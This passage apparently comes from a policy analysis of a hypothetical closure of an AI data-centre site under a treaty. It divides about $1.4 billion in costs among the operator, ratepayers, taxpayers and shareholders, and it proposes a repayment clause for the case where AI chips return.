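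| Local utility equipment after the contract | $17 million | Ratepayers | Taxpayers $14 million, shareholders $3 million |
| **Total** | **$1,365 million** | **Operator $1,257 million, ratepayers $108 million** | **Operator $697 million, taxpayers $647 million, shareholders $21 million** |

The second division is fairer if the order is a security measure, because households pay nothing through their bills and the operator still has a reason to find a good tenant. The first division costs the government nothing and may be acceptable for one site with a rich owner, but it would be much riskier for ratepayers after many closures.

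The treaty's members pay nothing under either division, because in this scenario the national authorities emptied the site when they could not secure it. If the Technical Body had requested the closure instead, a common fund could cover some or all of the taxpayers' $647 million.

Finding a tenant matters more than choosing either way of dividing the costs. Without the cloud company as a tenant, the total loss would rise to about $2.1 billion if the owner sold the parts for the low estimate of $259 million. The table leaves out upkeep, unwanted power purchase agreements, regional transmission upgrades and lost county taxes, which would need separate settlements.

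The government should also ask for repayment if AI chips come back. If the site were worth $2 billion again after five years, as in the earlier example, much of the loss that taxpayers covered would be gone. A repayment clause could return up to $560 million to taxpayers, but it should leave the operator some of the gain, because the operator would otherwise have little reason to keep the site ready.
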